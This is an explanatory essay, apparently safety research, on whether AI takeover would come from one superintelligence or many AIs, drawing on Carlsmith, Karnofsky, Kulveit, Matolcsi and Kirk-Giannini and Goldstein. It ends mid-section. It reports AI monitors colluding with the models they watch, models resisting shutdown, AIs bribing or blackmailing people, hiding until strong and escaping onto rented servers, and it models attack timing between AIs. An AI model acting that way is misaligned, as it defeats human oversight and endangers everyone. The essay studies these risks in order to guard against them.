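# One misaligned superintelligence or many AI systems acting together, and how groups punish dissenters

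## One AI, many AIs, and what acting together means

Some researchers fear that AI systems will become able to take control of the world from humans, but they disagree about how this would happen. In the older picture, a single machine far cleverer than any person outwits its makers. Others imagine millions of AI systems that run companies, laboratories and armies, and together leave humans with no say in anything important. The result for humans could be the same, but the way there may differ, because a million AIs, unlike a single AI, have to cooperate or at least push in the same direction. Some of them might quarrel with the others or side with humans.

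Both scenarios concern misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that learned to please its users because pleasing replies were rewarded, and so began encouraging dangerous ideas. A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs working as one, that far exceeds humans at almost every important task. The definition includes groups because a large enough collective may have such abilities even if none of its members does.

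Whether a superintelligence could take over depends on its rivals as well as its own abilities. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a level of "technological and other advantages" that enables an AI "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in an essay from Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*). Because the advantage is relative, a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* makes this point, and adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

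An outcome is unipolar if one AI holds decisive power, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define a multipolar outcome as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. A unipolar world can still contain many minds. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. He allowed that it might contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does. He even counted as a singleton a world whose cultures had all come to accept the same values. How many powers are at the top is therefore a separate question from how many AIs there are, and the second is harder to answer.

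### Counting AIs

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits a group of 10,000 autonomous agents. Both descriptions are accurate. About 10,000 agents ran at once on the same underlying model, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages within their group during the Navier–Stokes work. Other groups tried other approaches, and OpenAI's staff used another AI tool, Codex, to carry the most useful findings between groups. Partway through, the company moved the agents to a newer version of the model. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours converting the proof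 into a form a computer could check. One could defend counting all this as the work of one AI, two or three, or ten thousand.

People are easy to tell apart as individuals because each person has one body, one memory and one set of purposes. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit suggests that plants are a better comparison for AI systems. Pando is a grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks on a single root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that the rest still stand if it is cut down, but the whole grove is also, by some estimates, the largest organism on Earth. With a chatbot, the individual might likewise be one conversation, the model behind every conversation, or the family of models that keeps its name and character across updates.

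*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes several things that two AIs can share. They may have the same weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds. They may also read the same text, draw on the same store of notes, or receive the same reward in training. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a developer could let Claude and GPT take turns in a task and reward them as if they were one player, so that they share a reward but have different weights. The developer could also have one model play red, blue and green in a game and train each colour on its own score.

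These details matter for safety because companies may use one model to monitor another, and both may descend from the same original model. *Different senses* argues that models with a common training history are more likely to share a fault such as scheming (hiding their real aims from their overseers), and may be able to pass each other hidden signals more easily. When the same fault appears in many AIs because they share training, data or design, it is called a correlated failure, and it can happen without any communication between them.

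Arbel and colleagues complicate the question further with a story set in 2030, in which a householder accepts an AI's offer to speed up their internet connection. The AI spawns seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Months later the FBI comes to the householder's door because something in the chain broke into a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the other companies' models are part of it. Some of the participants no longer exist. An AI can also survive the replacement of all its parts, like the ship of Theseus, as OpenAI's agents arguably did when they changed models in mid-proof. Arbel and colleagues propose identifying an agent by its goals, as an entity or collection of entities that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of them. They concede that goals are hard to observe,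 since two instances might behave alike while pursuing different ends.

Other writers count AIs differently because they are counting for other purposes. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which asks which systems might deserve moral protection, treats every running instance as a separate subject. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that one can avoid the problem of counting individuals by measuring computation instead. Carlsmith used to count AIs as one agent if they shared a lineage and a set of goals that did not depend on which copy achieved them. He now leans towards calling each copy of a set of weights a separate AI, but admits that this gives odd results too, since a single exchange with a chatbot may pass through several copies.

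The most useful definition for the question of takeover comes from a footnote to *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The footnote treats powerful thinking machinery of any size as a single AI provided that it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows", so instances that work toward the same end are parts of one AI. It calls the matter "more semantic than substantive", which is fair as long as everyone knows which instances compete, but often nobody will know. Under this definition, two AIs with different goals might also count as one if they struck a bargain so firm that they never competed again. Calling them one AI would then obscure the fact that a bargain was holding them together and might fail.

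Kaj Sotala (2016) had already written that if several AIs share information so fully that all of them can work on the same data at once, the difference between many collaborating AIs and one AI with many subunits "may be more a question of degree". The difference becomes clearer when each AI has developed its own concepts and has to translate what the others send. That seems right, and it means that the number of AIs can change over time, as copies that start out identical learn different things.

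Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether AI models treat their copies as themselves. They told five openly available models that an identical deployment existed elsewhere, with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to, with no mention of what the model should want or do. After this training, versions that identified with their weights called the copy "me" in 70% of answers, versions that identified with their goal did so in 80%, and versions that identified with the running process never did. These are replies to written scenarios from models altered for the experiment, so they don't show how a commercial system would act. But they suggest that a fairly small amount of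 training can change what a model treats as itself.

Arbel and colleagues find a hint of the same concern in unaltered models. They cite experiments in which the research group Palisade told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. But the threat of never running again may have caused the increase by itself, without the claim about the only copy.

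### Four cases

Since no single count will serve, it is better to sort the possibilities by what holds the AIs together. Carlsmith separates power-seeking by one AI from power-seeking by several, and divides the latter into coordinated and uncoordinated kinds. Giving copies a place of their own yields four cases:

1. A single agent. One AI seeks power on its own account and needs no partner.
2. Copies with one goal. Many instances of a model want the same outcome and do not mind which of them brings it about.
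3. AIs with different goals that agree to act together. Each expects the joint plan to serve its own ends better than going it alone.
4. AIs that agree on nothing, but whose separate actions add up to harm.

A single agent is "coordinated with itself by default", in Carlsmith's phrase. Copies of an AI are nearly as coordinated, unless they are selfish. If each copy wants power for itself in particular, the copies are rivals, as an egoist's clones would be, and they belong in the same category as AIs with different goals.

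AIs that act together by agreement require more explanation. One has to show that they can coordinate, that each values a share of the winnings more than the alternatives, and that they would not do better by dealing with some group of humans. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that is assigned to monitor another and knowingly approves its bad behaviour. This is collusion, which means cooperation between AIs, open or tacit, against the interests or instructions of the humans they serve.

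AIs can act together without any agreement, but their actions have to coincide. Carlsmith imagines one company's model going rogue, and people turning for help to a second company's model, which then goes rogue for its own reasons. If the two events happen years apart, humans have time to deal with each. The harm also doesn't have to come from a rebellion. Kulveit compares AIs to the European colonizers, many of whom never coordinated or had a common plan, but who remade whole continents because they shared assumptions and incentives.

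### The prisoner's dilemma

AIs with different goals face an old problem when they try to agree. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game, soon known as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they could have been. The players are usually described as two suspects in separate cells, but they could also be two AIs, A and B, that have both broken their instructions and know about each other. Their overseers offer each AI a reward for reporting the other, and each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, where a higher number means that the AI gets more of what it wants.

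| | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports B** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 for silence and 5 for reporting. If B reports, A gets 0 for silence and 1 for reporting. Reporting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the game is symmetrical. Both report and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent. The same dilemma arises with any numbers that rank betraying a loyal partner first, mutual loyalty second, mutual betrayal third, and loyalty to a traitor last.

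Game theorists call silence here "cooperating" and reporting "defecting". A defector is a member who breaks an agreement or rule for its own gain. In this example the cooperation is collusion, and humans are better off when it collapses, even though the terms sound like praise and blame.

The dilemma depends on there being two players. If A and B are copies that both care only about the total, mutual silence is now worth 6 to each of them, a single report 5 and two reports 2. A then does better by staying silent whether B stays silent (6 against 5) or reports (5 against 2), so the dilemma disappears. Kulveit recommends trying to make your right hand fence against your left with toothpicks, to see that a fight is easy to stage but very hard to actually have. A safety scheme that sets two AIs against each other may face the same difficulty if they are really one player.

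### Why policing enters the debate

Punishment can sustain collusion between AIs with different goals, as a shared goal does between copies. Suppose that other AIs take more than 2 points from any AI that reports its partner. Reporting a silent partner now brings less than 3 points, and if the partner also reports, reporting brings less than −1 while silence brings 0. Silence is then the better choice whatever the partner does, so the collusion holds. If the other AIs punished silence instead, collusion would be even harder to sustain than it was without punishment.

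Human groups constantly enforce norms, the rules of behaviour that members expect of one another, through approval or punishment. They punish thieves and cheats, but also dissenters, who reject the group's rule or aim itself and whom a religion calls heretics. Norms among AIs could protect humans or harm them. A society of AIs might restrain a rogue member that attacked humans, much as neighbours restrain a burglar. Or the AIs might have an understanding at humans' expense and punish an AI that warned people about it.

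Which of these happens depends on what the norms protect. Bostrom imagined a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents had adopted the code and could monitor one another, the rest might benefit from joining, whatever they thought of it. This could happen even if the code were not kind to humans. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that it probably would not be. In the book's analogy, other AIs would no more see an AI as a thief for taking human property than neighbours see a farmer as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The analogy assumes that humans would have as little to offer or threaten as hens do. That is plausible for AIs far beyond human ability, but much less so for AIs that still depend on people for electricity and chips.

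Punishment also has to fall on the right party, which is difficult when it is unclear how to count AIs. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for Betty's wrongdoing and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, no penalty will deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work. AI copies could be like the twins in the second case. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting a model down and handing its work to an identical deployment, the versions that identified with their goal approved in 95% of their decisions, compared with 47% for the models before training. Losing one copy might hardly be a punishment for such an AI.

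## When the number of AIs changes the danger

Chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to the forests they live in, although no single person or institution rules the world. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses this comparison to argue that the danger for humans is being shut out of power, whether by one AI or by many. So a forecast that power will stay divided among AIs is not reassuring by itself.

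### Outnumbered by equals

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He supposed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do from a computer would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run, figures he adjusted from estimates in a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The computers that trained the AI could then run it for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run 300 million copies at once for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money, which their owner could spend on more hardware and more copies.

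The size of this population depends on how much more computation it takes to train an AI than to run it. If training took only 10²⁷ operations and running each copy took as much computation as before, the training computers could support about 300,000 copies for a year, comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than the population of a nation. But an owner who had paid a thousand times less for training could probably afford more computers. A developer that had spent its whole budget on training might be unable to pay to run the copies at first, but Karnofsky expected investors to soon put up the same amount again once they saw what the AI could do.

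Karnofsky assumed that the copies would work together against humans, and asked who would win. He thought the AIs would. They could bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, make money on financial markets, and stay hidden until they had enough robots and weapons to fight openly. He gave little weight to the hope that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check, because if all the AIs are on one side, the only balance of power that matters is between AIs and humans.

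The argument depends heavily on that "if", because three hundred million AIs would need some way to agree on a plan, keep it secret and carry it out, and even small differences between their goals might split them. The argument does show that many ordinary AIs could be as dangerous as one extraordinary AI if they acted together. It also means that keeping the number of AIs low is weak protection, since a single AI that escaped onto rented servers could make many copies of itself.

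### Relying on AIs to restrain AIs

Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability" for a situation in which humans keep their power only because they succeed in restricting what AIs can do, or because AIs with a real chance of taking that power choose not to. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, and Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid it. By the time the first superintelligence appeared, slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world, and earlier models at the same company would have done a great deal of work to secure its computers and test its monitoring. Other companies' AIs might be close behind.

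But all these reasons for hope involve other powerful AIs. If people use them to guard the strongest AI, they come to depend on the guards, which might side with it or stop working for humans. Carlsmith lists some helpers that could not rebel, such as tools whose workings humans can verify and AI systems that pursue no long-term goals. In some fields, defence may also be so much easier than attack that weaker minds can contain stronger ones. He still expects the default path to lead to global vulnerability of some kind.

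Whether AIs would take a chance to seize power depends on their incentives. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears the consequences of failure. An AI would face a similar choice. But if it were almost certain to succeed and had many ways to do so, it could ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it had few objections to. Even a slight preference for ruling the world might then be enough to make it try.

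Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to a group of AIs that can easily coordinate a takeover, and to AIs that can each easily go rogue alone. So the number of AIs has little effect on their incentives when takeover is easy. It matters more when takeover is hard, because each AI has to consider the risk of failing and, if it needs partners, the risk they pose.

### The AI Collective

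*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that any superintelligence built with methods like the current ones would kill everyone, so the claim should also hold for a crowd of human-level AIs that are superintelligent only as a group. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (David Matolcsi, 2025) offers such a crowd as a counterexample. Matolcsi first imagines that someone scans the brain of a clever and decent friend and runs billions of copies of it on computers at a hundred times human speed. Within years, the copies might do centuries of research and surpass everyone else in science, business and war. But they probably wouldn't kill everyone, because they would share the friend's decency.

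Nobody can copy a brain in this way, and Matolcsi uses the example only for comparison. He proposes that companies may learn to use techniques similar to today's to train an AI about as clever, cooperative and decent as the friend. Billions of fast copies of it would then form an "AI Collective", which would fit the book's definition of a superintelligence but would probably leave humanity alive.

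The plan is attractive mainly because each member is weak. The book distinguishes AIs that cannot yet take over the world, which developers can study and correct, from AIs that can, where a single mistake may be final. One human-level copy running at normal speed is still in the first, safe category. Its developers could set it tasks that last for months, catch it when it misbehaves and retrain it. The danger comes later, when they start billions of copies at once. To reduce it, Matolcsi suggests switching off every copy after twenty years of its own experience and keeping most copies less than a year old, so that a new copy can monitor each old one. The copies could also filter what they read in slightly different ways, so that a piece of text that corrupts its readers would be less likely to reach them all.

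Commenters disagreed with several steps. Zack_M_Davis pointed to a chapter of the book that argues that AIs do not end up with the goals their makers train them for, which would rule out the decent AI that the argument starts with. Matolcsi replied that the book is about superhuman AI, and that claiming even human-level AIs can hardly be made nice would be new and surprising. J Bostock thought the trouble would start when many AIs interact. When language models talk among themselves for a long time, the conversation drifts to spirals, candles and the void, and Bostock expected a superintelligent version of this to go "horrendously". Matolcsi thought that those conversations lack structure, and that fresh copies instructed to watch for drift could keep them on track. Another commenter noted that some text might be especially good at corrupting fresh copies, and would then do so repeatedly.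 The commenter plex doubted that even a huge crowd of friendly, humanlike minds would be stable.

Another commenter expected the collective to break into warring factions. Human groups with incompatible aims, such as control of the same land, would each try to win over some of the copies, and copies that wanted to multiply would come to outnumber those that didn't. Steve Byrnes, who works on AI safety, added that even a workable plan would not save anyone if other developers raced ahead with whatever gave them the most powerful system soonest. Matolcsi largely agrees with Byrnes. He says his objection is "kind of irrelevant in practice", since people would probably go on to build faster and more unified minds, and that relying on the plan would be deeply irresponsible. He denies only that the plan is more than 90% likely to fail.

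That claim is modest and reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the good behaviour of one copy is evidence about a billion. Testing copies one at a time cannot answer this, because those tests leave out the condition of being among many copies. The plan also relies on copies to notice each other's mistakes. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of spotting a harmful plan, ten reviewers would all miss it about once in a thousand times. But if they all had the same blind spot, ten reviewers would be no more likely than one to catch a plan that fell within it.

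### A hundred AIs with a 10% chance each

The main argument for preferring many AIs raises the same question of independence. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein make this argument in a draft paper on how likely it is that a single AI will prevail, which they call the polarity problem. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also have some influence over the rest by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

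Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned. If each one's alignment is independent of the others', the chance that none is aligned is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If all 100 were trained in the same way, and that training either works for all of them or leaves the same flaw in all of them, the chance that none is aligned is 90%, the same as with a single AI. Someone who thought the two situations equally likely would put the chance at about 45%. The expected number of aligned AIs is ten in all three cases, but when the AIs share their training, that average comes from a 10% chance that all 100 are aligned and a 90% chance that none is.

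One ally might not be enough. It could perhaps warn people of a plot, if the other AIs could not silence it, but defending the world's power grids or winning a war could take many more allies. The next table shows the chance that at least a given number of the 100 AIs are allies.

| Allies needed | Independent AIs | One shared flaw or none | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | 10% | 55% |
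| 5 | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% | 32% |
| 15 | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% | 5% |
| 51 | almost 0 | 10% | 5% |

If humans need only a few allies among the hundred AIs, independence is an enormous advantage. But if they need fifteen or more, they are better off with AIs that are either all aligned or all misaligned, because independent AIs will almost certainly include only a small minority of allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that humanity may need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, but their argument depends on how large that critical mass is. The allies may also be weaker than their number suggests because, as they mention, aligning an AI may impose an "alignment tax" that leaves it slightly less capable than its unaligned rivals.

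Failures among real AIs would probably be partly correlated. Copies of one model are likely to fail together, and Carlsmith notes that some correlation plausibly remains even between models that different companies train with similar techniques. An AI from a company with notably different methods is more likely to stay loyal when another company's AI goes rogue. Counting independent kinds of training is therefore more useful than counting AIs. If the hundred AIs came from five companies, and each company's AIs were all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of having no allies would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. It would take 22 such companies to bring the chance below 10%.

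Making AIs more different from one another might reduce both the correlation between them and each one's chance of being aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that a method that aligns one AI may not work on a very different one. Suppose variety made a hundred AIs independent but cut each one's chance of being aligned from 10% to 1%. Humans would then have one ally on average, and a 37% chance of having none. That is much better than the 90% chance of having none if the AIs were all aligned or all misaligned together, with a 10% chance of alignment. But if humans needed ten allies, the independent AIs would be very unlikely to provide them.

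### Lag, attack and defence

Humans can benefit from having several superintelligences only if several survive. Most of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft is about how likely this is. They assume that AIs seek power and can improve themselves, so the first one able to attack has a reason to disable its rivals before they can interfere with its plans. The rivals have a reason to prepare a defence. What matters is which happens first, and the authors' Lag-Attack-Defense model therefore measures everything in time:

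- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is pursuing its own goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

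If the clock starts when the first AI begins its takeoff, that AI can attack at time TT + AT. The second AI starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attack therefore comes first if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT,

which simplifies to

AT < LT + DT.

If the leading AI's attack time is shorter than the follower's lag time and defence time combined, the leader prevails. If the attack time is longer, both survive. The condition favours the attacker, since a follower that can defend itself as fast as the leader can attack still loses because it starts late.

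Takeoff time has dropped out of the formula, which may seem surprising. Bostrom had argued that the shape of a takeoff matters, and gave the example of a project with a six-month lead in a takeoff that lasts a year. If progress is slow for the first nine months and very fast for the last three, the leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival even reaches the fast stage. In the simple model this makes no difference, because a completed defence stops any attack, however much stronger the attacker is. That is one of eight assumptions:

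1. The leader can attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower can defend itself or pursue its other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has not completed its defence.
6. There is only one round of actions.
7. Each AI chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
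8. The AIs cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

Nobody knows the real times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. The simplest way is to ask which of the three times is likely to be longest. One AI is sure to prevail if either lag time (LT) or defence time (DT) is longer than attack time (AT). Someone who expects the lag to last months, attacks to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack might give a probability of 0.70 to the order LT > AT > DT, 0.20 to LT > DT > AT, and 0.01 to each of the two orders in which defence takes longest. These add up to 0.92, so the chance that one AI prevails is at least 92%. It may be higher, because one AI may also prevail in some of the remaining 8% of cases, where attack takes longest. For example, a 10-day attack succeeds if the lag is 8 days and defence then takes another 5.

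A more precise method treats each time as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation (how widely the values spread around the mean). The paper gives two examples, which fit the following table assuming the unit is a day.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 60, deviation 3 | mean 6, deviation 1 | mean 3, deviation 1 | about 100% |
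| mean 15, deviation 3 | mean 30, deviation 3 | mean 3, deviation 1 | about 0.3% |

In the upper row, the attack comes 57 days before the defence is ready, on average. In the lower row, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack. These results are close to certainty because the example uses small deviations. A deviation of 10 days would be reasonable for the lag in the lower row, since the technology does not exist yet. Using 10 days instead of 3 would raise the chance that one AI prevails from 0.3% to about 13%. The model is more useful for seeing what the answer depends on than for forecasting.

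Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think the real values favour a single winner. They rely partly on research into cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If an attacker and a defender each find one of the many flaws in a system, the defender is safe only if both have found the same one. Heavier investment may reverse this, because a defender that finds and repairs nearly every flaw leaves the attacker with little to use. Lag time is shorter when there are more developers, because the gaps between one AI and the next are smaller. It would be longer if AI abilities improved in sudden, unpredictable jumps.

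### When the leader holds back

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax the first four assumptions. An AI that weighs its options will attack only if it expects to do better that way than by living alongside its rival. Suppose it values victory at 100, living alongside its rival at 50 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of victory is above one in six, because at one in six the expected value of attacking is (1/6 × 100) + (5/6 × 40) = 50. If other AIs would cut it off from trade or strike back, so that failure was worth −100, it would need a chance of victory above 75%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless it faces a substantial penalty for failing.

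Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attack. A follower can beat a leader that defends itself only if AT + LT < DT, so its lag makes a successful attack harder. The follower also risks being attacked while it prepares. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has to account for both problems, and may prefer to defend itself.

A larger number of AIs has a similar effect, because an AI that wants to rule alone must defeat every rival. It must divide its resources among the attacks while guarding against more potential attackers. If it had an independent 92% chance of defeating each of ten rivals, its chance of defeating all ten would be 43%. But if all ten had the same weakness in their software, a method that defeated one would probably defeat the rest, and the chance of defeating all ten could be close to 92%. A flaw that many AIs share could therefore harm humans in two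 ways, by depriving them of allies and by making it easier for one AI to conquer the others.

More AI developers would shorten the lag, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide never to build such AIs, or to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore do not conclude that the world should have as many developers as possible. They are more confident about making a failed attack worse for the attacker and about improving defences, for instance with software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically, which would also help humans defend themselves. Their model is less suited to conflicts between AIs and humans, because humans have no takeoff and no lag, and conquering them would probably look more like an ordinary war than breaking into a computer.

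### War between AIs

Several superintelligences might survive and fight one another for years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of such a conflict even if many of the AIs were aligned. They still tentatively prefer a world with many AIs, but accept that gambling on a single AI might be safer if lasting conflict were likely enough.

By their own numbers, one AI gives humanity a 10% chance of coming through safely. A hundred independent AIs will almost certainly include some allies, so the larger group is the better bet if those allies have more than a 10% chance of bringing humanity safely through whatever happens between the AIs. That threshold seems easy to meet if allies can shield people from attack. But if any single hostile superintelligence could kill everyone regardless of what the others did, a hundred independent AIs would be worse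 than one, because they would almost certainly include a hostile one too.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers a little evidence about how current AI agents behave in war games. The language models in its games could choose to attack one another. In the basic version, both agents attacked in the same period in 27 of the 52 wars, and only one attacked in the other 25. In the multipolar version, 51 of 65 wars had more than one attacker. The larger number of agents could explain this increase even if each agent was no more warlike. If two agents that decide independently attack together in 52% of their wars, adding a third agent with the same habits would raise the share of wars with more than one attacker to about 79%, and the actual share was 78%. Other conditions seem to have mattered more. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended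 in war, and simultaneous attacks by both sides became more common. When the agents could communicate, simultaneous attacks made up a smaller share of the wars.

A large number of superintelligences could be dangerous even if every one obeyed its owner. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that humanity could survive several human-controlled superintelligences if there were only a few, such as some controlled by different governments. This reverses the argument about allies, because here one reckless owner could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each owner had an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 5% with five owners and about 63% with a hundred.

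## How many AIs can harm humans without agreeing to

Many AIs could leave humans powerless without attacking anyone or agreeing to do it. They might compete so hard with one another that humans no longer matter, or do so much of the world's work that institutions stop needing people. Each might also assume that some other AI was checking whether the result was safe. In these cases there might be no culprit to look for, as there is with a reckless owner or an attacking AI.

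### Competition that leaves humans out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI before its publication, thought that competition would protect humans. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he pointed out that the world already contains powerful agents whose aims most people don't share, such as China and Amazon. Rivals and laws keep such agents in check, and he expected them to do the same with AIs.

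Carlsmith replied by imagining a world with many very powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are about equally strong, so none can conquer the rest. But humans, and the institutions that serve them, can no longer compete with any of them. Carlsmith expects humans would lose their power in this world, and its future would revolve around clicks.

These AIs restrain one another only because each can hurt the others. Suppose one of them wants more electricity. It has a reason not to take it from a rival, which would retaliate. But if it takes the electricity from a town, the residents cannot do much about it, and the other AIs lose nothing. It might not even need the residents to visit its website, since software can click on links too. An AI that spared the town would grow more slowly than one that did not.

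The disagreement is therefore about whether humans would stay strong enough to matter. Carlsmith sees two ways they might. They could build aligned AIs that match the misaligned ones, which would work but may be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as armies, control of computer chips, and software that has no aims of its own. He calls the second option "a temporary fix if it works at all", because the AIs would keep improving.

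Aschenbrenner also found it implausible that many different AIs would all fail in the same way and deceive people together from the start. Carlsmith answered that the AIs would only have to be misaligned. If nobody knows how to align advanced AIs, every developer's AIs will be misaligned, whether or not they cooperate. Aschenbrenner expected that people could tell one AI to fight another. But people would then want their own AI to win, and would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom even though they could not trust it.

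Carlsmith's example starts after humans have dropped out of the competition, so it doesn't show how they would get there.

### Institutions that stop needing people

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives one answer in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. An AI that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because there is no quick way to measure whether he decided well. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. Christiano fears that as AIs improve, society will get more of what it can measure and less of what people want.

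At first people would notice such problems and correct them. If a police force cut reported crime by discouraging complaints, the government could set it a better target. But as the world grew more complicated, people would need AIs to choose the targets too, and those AIs would also pursue something measurable. Eventually millions of AIs with simple goals would work against any large reform. Investors would still own companies and try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers would have become good at convincing them they had succeeded.

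*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this worry into an argument about why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer these systems deliberately to some extent, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also serve people because they need human participation. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers to spread them, which has limited how deadly they could be.

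AI could remove these needs one by one. A company that replaced its staff with AIs would save money, and its competitors would have to do the same or lose business. People would then earn less and buy less, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenues, which can ignore their citizens more easily than states that live on taxes. If AIs also did the work of police and soldiers, rulers would have less to fear from a revolt.

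People might still live comfortably after losing most of their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

A healthy institution may not be able to reliably rescue a failing one. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them. The rescue would work only as long as the state remained on their side. All of this could happen without a plot by AIs, even if each AI did exactly what its user asked and each company or government was only trying to keep up with its rivals.

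### Leaving the checking to others

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed others had noticed it too. This is an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because somebody else might deal with it.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in teams of AI agents. They asked five of Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. To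 catch 95% of those cases, the program had to treat at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more patients and staying within budget.

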